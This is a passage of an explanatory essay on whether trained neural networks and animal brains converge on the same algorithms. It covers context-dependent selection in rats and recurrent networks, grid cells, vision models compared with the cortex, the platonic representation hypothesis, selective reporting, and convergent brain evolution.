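They assumed that the choice axis is a line attractor, so activity returns to it after a push. A tone pushes the activity by a vector $\mathbf{i}$, partly along the line and partly away from it. The activity may also move along the line as it returns. For small pushes, the total movement along the line is the dot product $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}$, where the "selection vector" $\mathbf{s}$ depends on how the neurons in the region affect one another.

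A tone's pitch should move the activity further when the pitch rule applies than when it doesn't. The difference between the two cases is

$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \mathbf{s}_{\text{rel}}\cdot\mathbf{i}_{\text{rel}} - \mathbf{s}_{\text{irr}}\cdot\mathbf{i}_{\text{irr}}$$

where "rel" and "irr" stand for relevant and irrelevant. If a bar marks the average over the two cases and $\Delta$ the difference between them, we can rewrite this as

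$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i} + \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$$

The change in input, $\Delta\mathbf{i}$, has a part along the choice axis and a part at right angles to it, so there are three terms in all:

$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\parallel} + \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\perp} + \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$$

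Each term is a different way to make relevant tones count for more. The algebra implies that every circuit that fits the assumptions and solves the task must use one of the three or a mixture of them. The table gives a pure example of each in a two-dimensional circuit. The first number in each vector is the position along the choice axis, and the second is activity away from it.

| What changes with the rule | Input, relevant | Input, irrelevant | Selection vector, relevant | Selection vector, irrelevant |
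|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input along the choice axis | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Input away from the choice axis | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Selection vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In every row, a tone moves the choice by 1 when it is relevant and by 0 when it is not, but the movement takes a different course. A selection vector of (1, 1) can describe a circuit in which activity away from the line flows into it:

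$$\frac{dr_1}{dt} = r_2, \qquad \frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the position along the choice axis and $r_2$ is the activity away from it. An input of (1, 0) moves the choice immediately. An input of (0, 1) has no effect on the choice at first, but its effect grows as $1-e^{-t}$, where $t$ is measured in units of the circuit's time constant, so it reaches 0.63 after one unit and 0.95 after three. If the selection vector is (1, 0) instead, the $r_2$ activity from the (0, 1) input fades and the choice never moves.

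The mechanisms may also involve different parts of the brain. A change in input could come from sensory areas or the pathways to the frontal cortex, while a change in the selection vector has to happen in the region that makes the decision.

### Rats that differ and networks that don't

The difference in timing allowed Pagan and colleagues to test the theory on behaviour. If the rule changes the input along the choice axis, it should change the influence of early and late tones equally. With the two slower mechanisms, the rule should make less difference to tones near the end, because they have little time to affect the choice. In the two-dimensional example, a tone three time units before the decision has 95% of its full effect, while a tone half a unit before it has 39%.

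The rats performed similarly well but differed in how quickly the rule took effect in their neurons. Even a single rat could be fast for location and slow for pitch. These differences also appeared in the rats' choices, as the theory predicts. The neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73 across both features in all seven rats. The correlation is negative because a slow mechanism produces a neural curve that rises with time after a tone and a behavioural curve that falls towards the end of the series. The researchers used tones from the first half of each series for the neural measure and tones from the second half for the behavioural one, so the two could not agree merely because they shared data.

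This is good evidence that well-trained animals can solve the same task in different ways. It is less clear which mechanism each rat used. The measurements separate the fast mechanism from the two slow ones, but they don't distinguish between the slow ones, which are a change in input away from the choice axis and a change in the selection vector.

Artificial networks varied much less. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task by gradient descent, each from different random starting weights. Most of them relied mainly on changing the selection vector. Mante and colleagues had earlier found the same mechanism in networks trained on a similar task that monkeys also performed, judging either the motion or the colour of dots on a screen. Because the networks' activity resembled activity in the monkeys' brains, this mechanism became the leading explanation of how the brain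 performs such tasks.

Pagan and colleagues found two weaknesses in that argument. First, the mathematical approximation used in the earlier analysis could not have detected changes in the input. Second, with their three-term equation, they could build networks with any mixture of the mechanisms instead of relying on training to find one, and all of these networks produced average activity that looked much like the animals'. The resemblance therefore gave no reason to prefer the mechanism that training happens to find.

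Restricting the network's connections can reverse the preference. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained networks whose table of recurrent weights had "rank one", meaning that each weight is the product of one number for the receiving unit and one for the sending unit. These networks solved the task only by changing the input, because their selection vector could not change. To get a network that relied purely on changing the selection vector, the researchers had to design one with a more complex table of weights. A modeller who used only the simplest networks would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who let every weight vary freely.

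### How often trained networks agree

Researchers often analyze a single trained network and treat the result as a hypothesis about the brain, which is risky if another network trained in the same way would have given a different answer. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much such networks differ. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: storing a set of switchable signals, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves, and keeping track of position.

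The researchers grouped networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Within each group, they measured how similar the networks were in their weights, in how their activity changed over time, and in their errors on trials longer than those in training. Before comparing weights, they matched up the units so that two networks would not count as different just because their units were in a different order.

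| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes the network more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure towards simpler or sparser weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A harder task probably leaves fewer ways for the activity to develop. A network needs two stable states to store one two-valued signal, and eight to store three independently. Cao and Yamins had proposed this narrowing as a general principle, and the results support it for activity but not for weights. Harder tasks also push the weights farther from their random starting values, which may be why the final weights differ more.

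These results suggest that researchers should compare networks with animals on demanding tasks, and compare their activity rather than individual connections. But "more alike" is relative, and a smaller average distance doesn't show that two networks carry out the same steps. Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of size after adjusting the training so that it reshaped large and small networks to the same degree. Without this adjustment, larger networks may change less during training and end up more different from one another.

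Whether networks agree also depends on how much detail we include. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained 200 networks on the monkeys' task with motion and colour. They then looked for a much smaller circuit that could reproduce each network's activity and choices. This circuit had eight units: two for the rule, two for motion, two for colour and two for the choice.

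In the first network Langdon and Engel analysed, the small circuit accounted for 96% of the variation in activity. When the motion rule applied, the unit for that rule inhibited the colour units, and when the colour rule applied, the motion units were silenced. They tested this by weakening the inhibition of the colour units in the full network. As predicted, colour then influenced the network's choices under the motion rule.

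The 200 networks fell into three groups. In the largest, the connections for left and right were about equally strong, while in the other two they were unequal. All three groups used variants of the same method, suppressing the irrelevant information by inhibition. When Langdon and Engel analysed the networks as Mante and colleagues had, they also found a changing selection vector. They regard it as another description of the same inhibition.

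### From the networks back to the monkeys

Langdon and Engel also fitted their eight-unit circuit to recordings from two of the monkeys. Earlier analyses of these recordings had found that the prefrontal cortex represented irrelevant information almost as strongly as relevant information. The fitted circuit, however, showed clear suppression of the irrelevant information. The earlier methods had looked for patterns that correlated with motion or colour, without allowing these variables to affect each other. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections among the circuit's units, much of the suppression disappeared from their results too.

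One set of recordings can therefore support both conclusions, depending on the mapping. To find out which patterns matter for behaviour, Langdon and Engel returned to their artificial networks and trained a decoder to read motion from a network's activity, which worked even when motion was irrelevant. But stimulating the network along the decoder's pattern had little effect on its choices, while stimulating it along the pattern from the small circuit shifted them as expected.

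This test could not be repeated on the recorded monkeys, but their errors provided an indirect test. If suppression keeps irrelevant information out of the choice, it should be weaker when a monkey makes an error, and it was weaker in both monkeys. This supports the inhibitory account, although the eight-unit circuit describes only a small part of prefrontal activity. Its patterns accounted for 11% of the variation in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's.

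The function that each unit applies to its total input can change the method a network learns. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025), networks learned the motion and colour task with one of three functions: ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero; sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that never goes below zero; or tanh, which squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. Networks with ReLU or sigmoid learned to inhibit irrelevant information, while networks with tanh learned a different solution.

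Simple numbers illustrate both solutions. Suppose the rule lowers the input of an irrelevant ReLU unit by 2. If the stimulus adds 1, the total is −1 and the unit stays at 0, so the irrelevant information has no effect. In a tanh network, the rule might instead raise the irrelevant unit's input to 2 and lower the relevant unit's input to −2. Their activities are then 0.96 and −0.96, which cancel out. A stimulus that adds 2 to the relevant unit's input raises its activity from −0.96 to 0, but the same increase in the irrelevant unit's input raises its activity only from 0.96 to just under 1.

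The two methods behave differently when the irrelevant stimulus is much stronger than any in training. In the ReLU example, a stimulus of 3 overcomes the inhibition and gives the unit an activity of 1. The tanh unit can hardly change because it is already close to its limit. Tolmachev and Engel found this difference in the trained networks, where strong irrelevant stimuli affected the choices of the ReLU networks but not those of the tanh networks.

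People are more like the ReLU networks in this respect. In the Stroop task, for example, they make more mistakes naming the colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. Some tanh units also in effect fire at a negative rate, which real neurons can't do. The tanh network's solution is more robust, but it is probably the wrong model of an animal.

Recordings from animals can sometimes help to choose between networks that perform equally well. In the preprint *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce the activity of eight muscles in a macaque reaching for targets, and varied how much training could change the recurrent connections. At one extreme, those connections stayed random and the network learned only how to read out the muscle signals. All the networks produced the signals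 with similar accuracy, but those with random connections matched recordings from the motor cortex poorly. Networks with a small amount of learned structure matched best, though how much better depended on the measure of similarity.

### The dispute over grid cells

An animal can keep track of its position in the dark by adding up its movements, which researchers call path integration. This is the two-dimensional version of how the fly's compass tracks direction. Grid cells, found in a part of the rodent brain called the entorhinal cortex, may help with this. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains that a grid cell fires whenever the rat reaches a corner of an imaginary grid of triangles covering the floor. Each firing spot has six neighbours at equal distances, so the pattern is hexagonal. The paper presented a hand-built network that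 produced such patterns and tracked position accurately.

In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to track their position and found units that fired in grid-like patterns. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells, since networks trained only to track position had apparently developed something similar. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found such units in networks that navigated by vision, "under a proper setting of training parameters". They also reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, which weakens the inference that a network with grid-like units is performing path integration.

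Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the explanation in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the design, the units' activation function and the outputs they had to produce. Nearly 90% learned to track their position. Only about 10% of those had activity that could count as grid-like, even though a network needed just one such unit to be included.

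Whether a network developed grids depended especially on what it was trained to output. Networks trained to output their coordinates did not develop grids. Those that did usually had to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells, each active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Real place cells have no such ring, and they vary in the size and number of the areas where they fire. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the artificial place cells more realistic, the grids tended to disappear.

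A theory by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained some of the successful networks, explains why the ring matters. In a simplified version of the network, the most efficient patterns are waves across the floor, and the network favours the waves that are strongest in its targets. If a target is a narrow bump of width $\sigma_1$ minus a wider bump of width $\sigma_2$, with equal volumes, the strength of a wave with $k/2\pi$ crests per unit of distance is proportional to

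$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

The second bump reduces the strength to zero at $k = 0$, where there is no wave, and moves the peak from there to a positive $k$. For bump widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the strongest waves have crests about 65 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles this distance, so the modeller's choice of widths sets the size of the grid.

The hexagons come from three such waves that cross at angles of 60°. The waves add up to 3 where their crests meet, but their sum never falls below −1.5. According to the theory, this pattern tends to form when units can't have negative activity, because they then respond differently to high peaks and shallow troughs. The tanh function treats the two alike. Tolmachev and Engel cite an experiment in which grid-like units appeared in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks, as the theory predicts.

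Sorscher and colleagues replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory predicted no grids in most of the networks that lacked them, and that grids appear reliably when the theory's conditions hold. This is a good answer to the low percentage of networks with grids, which depends on how many networks the critics chose to train outside those conditions. It is a weaker answer to the main objection, because path integration alone doesn't explain grids if they also require targets with a particular shape.

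The grid-like units may also contribute little to tracking position. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells are responsible for path integration* (2023), researchers removed units from a trained network. The network could still track its position without the units that looked most like grid cells, but not without another group, many of which fired in parallel bands. Looking only for the grid pattern would therefore have identified the wrong units as responsible for tracking position.

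The two sides now disagree less than they appear to. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and others trained networks that developed several sets of grid cells without any place cells as targets. They required the network to give different places clearly different patterns of activity, and to return to the same pattern when it came back to the same place by another route. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derived grid cells mathematically from a similar list of requirements, including non-negative and limited firing. Theorists are still proposing other principles, as in *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025).

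So networks can develop grid cells, but learning to track position isn't enough to make them do so. We don't yet know which of the additional requirements also applies in a rodent's brain. We can't find out just by training more networks, because several sets of requirements lead to the same grid pattern.

### What vision models share with the cortex

Researchers have made far more comparisons of this kind in vision, where they can show the same photographs to networks, monkeys and people. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 models that differed in design, training task and training images. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer.

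They then computed how similar every pair of images was in each model, and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension gives every image a number that is zero or higher. One might have high numbers for animals, for example, and another for images with a certain texture. The researchers scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. A score of 0 is chance level, and 1 would mean every model had exactly the same dimension.

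The highest score was 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied from model to model. Volunteers looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and judged what the images had in common. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object or another concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance. The volunteers could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions.

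Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The correlation across the 162 models was 0.74. Within each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions generally predicted the recordings better than the other half. The more widely shared half also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with 42% accuracy compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

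No single feature of the models explained these results. A model's size, accuracy and network type made no reliable difference to how widely shared its dimensions were. The training task had some influence, since among otherwise identical networks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on simpler visual tasks. Mahner and colleagues suggest that models and brains converge because the same visual world shapes both. Another possibility is that people mostly build models for tasks that people care about, a bias the researchers acknowledge in their sample.

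Untrained networks scored close to zero in this study, but the score measures agreement with trained models, not with the brain. A network could share almost nothing with the trained models and still predict some brain activity. Several groups have reported that networks with random weights rival trained ones as models of early visual areas.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) went further, reporting that an untrained network could match the brain better than a trained one. The study used brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs, and a small network trained on images 32 pixels wide. For each pair of photographs, Leutenegger measured how much the responses differed in the network and in a region of the brain, then checked whether the two sets of differences ranked the pairs in a similar order. A score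 of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation.

| Brain region and image width | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| V1, 224 pixels | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| V1, 32 pixels | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| LOC, 224 pixels | −0.003 | 0.008 |

V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and LOC is a later region that responds to objects. The untrained network had an advantage only in early visual areas, and in V1 that advantage disappeared when the photographs were the same size as the images used in training. The scores were also very low. A single brightness value for each photograph matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054.

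The advantage in V1 also depended on the analysis. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026), the same researcher tried 36 combinations of analysis choices, and the combination determined which network came out ahead. One choice was whether to put all of a network's units on the same scale before comparing images.

Rescaling a network's units can change which images appear most similar, even though the network itself hasn't changed. Suppose one unit responds to images A, B and C with 0, 10 and 5, and another responds with 0, 0 and 1. By ordinary distance, A and B are the most different pair, 10 apart, while C is about 5.1 from each of them. If we rescale both units to run from 0 to 1, A and B are 1 apart and C is about 1.1 from each, so A and B become the most similar pair.

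In Leutenegger's data, the untrained network was ahead by 0.030 before rescaling, but the trained network was ahead by 0.011 afterward. With one other distance measure, the untrained network stayed ahead even after rescaling. In scans from eight other people, the untrained network was not ahead in any analysis that used the standard scaling of the brain data. The original paper now includes a note that its main result is not robust. Trained networks still matched LOC better after rescaling.

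Some resemblance between an untrained network and V1 is unsurprising. The networks in these studies apply the same small filters across the whole image, so even with random weights they respond to local contrasts, as V1 does. A match with V1 is therefore weak evidence that training has produced anything in common with the brain, but a match with later regions is better evidence, because the network's layout is less likely to produce it without training.

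### Similar representations, different steps

Even a close match in a later region would be evidence about what the network and the brain represent, not how they compute it. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image and combine the results layer by layer, while transformers can compare distant parts of the image directly. These models process an image in quite different steps, yet they share dimensions. A network and a monkey could likewise reach similar representations in different ways.

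The usual measures are not designed to detect such differences. A ranking of image pairs describes a system's responses at one stage but not how each stage produces the next. Predicting neurons' activity from a model's dimensions, like decoding, shows that the information is available but not how either system uses it. Huang and colleagues found that changes that made their networks' activity more alike over time did not have the same effect on a measure of static representations.

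A match may also depend on which conditions researchers test. In the two-dimensional circuits for the rat task, changing the input away from the choice axis and changing the selection vector produce identical activity when a tone is relevant. The activity differs only when the tone is irrelevant, because one circuit then receives no input while the other receives input that fades. An experiment with only relevant tones would find a perfect match between two circuits that select information differently.

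Pagan and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by predicting how quickly each tone would take effect, and Langdon and Engel did so by changing connections and predicting the errors. The inferior temporal cortex would need a similar test. For example, researchers could disrupt an early stage of a vision model, use the model to predict which objects the later stages would then confuse, and check whether the corresponding disruption makes a monkey confuse the same objects.

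## What a shared algorithm would show about intelligence

Suppose a monkey and a vision model passed that kind of test and turned out to confuse the same objects for the same reason. The match could mean that any intelligent system has to recognise objects this way, but it would also fit other explanations that tell us much less about intelligence.

### Four explanations for a match

A network and a brain may share an algorithm because the task has only one good solution. Predicting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias comes close to this, since every optimal predictor has to keep something equivalent to the counts of heads and tails. If object recognition also had only one good solution, every system that did it well would use the same algorithm, even one that resembled a brain in no other way.

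The network and the animal may also share constraints. Both consist of many simple units that work in parallel, and limits on firing and energy may narrow the choice of algorithm further. A match would then be evidence about networks of this kind, but not about machines that work on other principles.

A network may also resemble a brain because its designers borrowed from the brain. Engineers based convolutional networks partly on what neuroscientists had learned about the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance was there before any training.

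Researchers may have kept the models that matched brains and dropped the rest. This can happen across a whole field without anyone hiding a result. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that a design's success depends partly on how well it suits the available computer hardware. The surviving models might therefore resemble people, and one another, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

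Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | What else we should find |
|---|---|
| The task has one good solution | Systems with very different parts use the same algorithm if they do the task well |
| Shared constraints | The match disappears when experimenters remove a constraint from the network |
| Borrowed design | The match appears before training, or only in networks with the borrowed feature |
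| Selective reporting | The match doesn't recur in new networks or new animals |

Networks that judged motion or colour learned a different method when their units could have negative activity, so the task alone did not determine what they learned.

### How selective reporting weakens the evidence

An invented example shows how much selective reporting matters. Suppose we give a 30% chance to the claim that a task forces every capable system to use a particular algorithm. If the claim is true, a trained network will match the animal with probability 0.9, because experiments sometimes go wrong. If it is false, a match still has probability 0.3, for one of the other reasons. We test one network, and it matches. The probability of the claim is now

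$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3}\approx0.56$$

Now suppose the researchers trained ten independent networks and reported only a match. If the claim is true, at least one match is almost certain. If it is false, the probability of at least one match is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 0.97. The report therefore barely changes our estimate:

$$\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times0.97}\approx0.31$$

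We would learn far more from all ten results. Seven matches would raise the probability of the claim to 0.73, and six would lower it to 0.12. But the calculation assumes that the networks are independent. Ten networks with the same layout and training images may all match for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

A match is also weaker evidence if the network's builders copied parts of its design from the animal. If they had copied so much that a match had probability 0.8 even when the claim was false, a single match would raise the claim's probability to only 0.33.

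The simplest safeguard is to report every model, as Mahner and colleagues did with their 162 vision models. They also repeated the analysis after leaving out whole families of models. The ranking by how widely the models' dimensions were shared stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.83, so no single family was responsible for the ranking.

Another safeguard is to correct for searching over many pairs of layers. Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they try every pair and report the best. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the best pair may look similar even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the inputs, so that they compare one model's response to a dog with the other's response to a bridge. They repeat the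 whole search after each of many shuffles and record the best score each time. The score from the unshuffled inputs has to beat nearly all of these. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether a real similarity comes from the task, the constraints or the design.

Researchers can also decide beforehand what would count as failure, but this is useful only if the claim could fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer. McCann reported that the error on one was 1.74 times the limit, and acknowledged that the other three were nearly impossible to fail in the main test because it compared the transformer with a description built from its own weights. The description failed a harder test that compared separately trained copies. McCann proposes that the copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a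 rotation, but this is one independent researcher's result and needs replication.

### The search for universal features

The idea that training leads different networks to learn the same things became a formal hypothesis in 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. A feature is something in the input that a unit or combination of units detects, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. The researchers had found units that detect curves in four vision networks of different designs, but described their evidence as "anecdotal". They also warned that two units can respond to many of the same images while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies.

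Some researchers have said it would be very strong evidence for universality if a network revealed a feature unknown to biologists, who then found it in an animal. One candidate they mentioned is the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other. A furry animal in front of a blurred background produces this pattern along its outline. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such units in one layer of a vision network and says the researchers would not have expected to find them.

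*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in mice. The researchers recorded neurons in V1 while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. Overnight, they used the network to design sets of images that should all excite a particular neuron while differing from one another as much as possible. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's best single image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

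Many of the neurons responded to almost any piece of a certain texture in one part of their patch of the visual field, but only to a fixed pattern in the other part. In 77% of the neurons analysed, the first part was tuned to finer detail than the second. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both help to find the boundaries of objects.

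This comes close to the evidence that Olah and colleagues wanted, and it is stronger because they had named the candidate six years earlier. However, the designed images came from a network fitted to recordings from mice, not one trained only on photographs. The match also covers only what the cells detect, not how they detect it.

Even among artificial networks, the evidence for shared circuits is mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how language models compare two numbers. Models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen family all relied on a few attention heads. In other families, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over many parts. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, pairs of vision models had more in common. A few hundred shared features were enough for both models to reach 89–98% of their full circuits' accuracy, though the models may also use other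 features for the same task.

Networks with similar internal representations can also give different answers. An earlier hypothesis was that networks become nearly interchangeable if they learn to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that more resistant networks did have more similar representations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the trend was not consistent on two smaller collections. On ordinary images, the more resistant networks gave the same answer less often. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements to the final layer, which converts the representation into an answer, and found that retraining this layer made the answers more alike. They conclude that universality is at best partial.

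### Do models converge as they improve?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made the broader claim that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. They expected the models to eventually arrive at the same statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality.

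They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. There, certain networks learn to judge whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, tend to occur close together, and the similarity they assign to the pair approaches

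$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

up to a constant. Suppose boats appear in 5% of scenes, the sea in 10%, and both in 4%. By chance they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes, so the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the ratio is the same for pictures as for text, and both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real descriptions leave out much of what a picture shows, and no picture can fully convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They found that more detailed captions made language models agree better with vision models, as their explanation implies.

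Huh and colleagues measured agreement by listing each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then calculating how much the lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each list contained 10 of 1,000 other items, two unrelated models would score 0.01 on average. The agreement is therefore above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

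Gröger and colleagues then applied their shuffling method to the claim and found that models can look more alike just because they are bigger. More layers give more pairs to search, and on many measures more units per layer raise the score that unrelated models get by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, but the distances between neighbours did not agree. Suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances differ greatly. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, in which models converge only on which items are close to which.

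This may be too pessimistic. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between the two groups of measures is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

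Shared design could also explain the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. We should treat the exact scores with caution because Gröger and colleagues found that this measure depends on model size. Untrained models may also be alike for a different reason from trained ones, so we can't just subtract one score from the other. Still, a high score doesn't prove that two models learned the same thing. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, which fits poorly with the idea that competence makes models more alike.

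Philosophers have questioned what the models are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the alignment may be spurious, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task, which researchers would have to do anyway to find a shared algorithm.

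### Brains that evolved separately

Comparisons between animals avoid the problem of borrowed design, since nobody modelled one animal on another. But two species can share a circuit because they inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case it evolved only once and does not count as two independent solutions. In the invented example, if inheritance alone gave a match a probability of 0.9, the match would leave the claim's probability unchanged at 0.3.

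Distant lineages are better evidence because each has had longer to change what it inherited. The best evidence comes from lineages that separated before either had the ability in question, so each had to evolve it independently.

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated roughly 320 million years ago. In both groups, learning and problem-solving depend heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Much of the mammalian pallium is the neocortex, whose neurons form layers, while most of the neurons in a bird's pallium form clusters. Yet some of the cells are similar. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* notes that zebra finch neurons that receive sensory information relayed by the thalamus have some of the same active genes as the corresponding neurons in the neocortex.

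Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited these similarities. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* argues against a common origin for the neocortex and the bird and reptile regions that researchers often compare with it, because they grow from different parts of the embryo. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* discusses a compromise in which both groups inherited the sensory pathways, but these took a new route into the neocortex in early mammals. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes the correspondence between the regions as still debated.

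Two studies from 2025 suggest that similar brain circuits in birds and mammals reflect both inheritance and convergence. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with similar roles formed at different times and in different regions, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron were shared, but many excitatory types had diverged, so the similar circuits seem to have evolved partly from inherited components. Neither study identified the algorithms the circuits run, and owls and guinea pigs seem to use different ones to locate sounds.

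Octopuses are much more distant from us. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had a far simpler nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. The vertical lobe, a part of its brain that is important for learning, spreads its input over about 25 million small cells, much as a fly's brain spreads odour signals over its Kenyon cells. But one step is different. Bidel and colleagues (2023) found that most of these small cells receive input from a single neuron, whereas a Kenyon cell adds up about six inputs, so most of the octopus's cells can't respond to a combination of signals as a Kenyon cell can.

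Even here, inheritance may explain part of the resemblance. Tomer and colleagues (2010) found similar patterns of active genes in the vertebrate pallium and in the part of a marine worm's brain that corresponds to the region containing Kenyon cells. They proposed that both evolved from a structure in a common ancestor.

The fly's compass, with its ring of neurons, is a better candidate for a shared algorithm. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found that the combined activity of direction-sensitive neurons in mice also stays close to a ring, even during sleep, when the mouse isn't turning. The evidence on how the activity shifts around the ring is less direct in mice than in flies.

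Artificial networks can help here because they inherited nothing from flies or mice. Cueva and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to add up turns, and the networks developed units that stored the heading and others that shifted it, with connections like those in the fly. This makes it more likely that networks of simple units have few good ways to do the task. But the researchers trained the networks to output the heading as a point on a circle, which may have made a ring more likely. The brains of flies and mice, like these networks, also consist of many connected units, so the similarity can't show that a completely different kind of machine would need the same algorithm.

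### What a mismatch would show, and what agreement would not

In the invented example, a single mismatch would lower the claim's probability from 0.3 to about 0.06, a more decisive change than a single match would produce. One clear exception would disprove a claim that every capable system must use the same algorithm. The rats used different mechanisms to ignore irrelevant tones, which is evidence against such a claim for their task.

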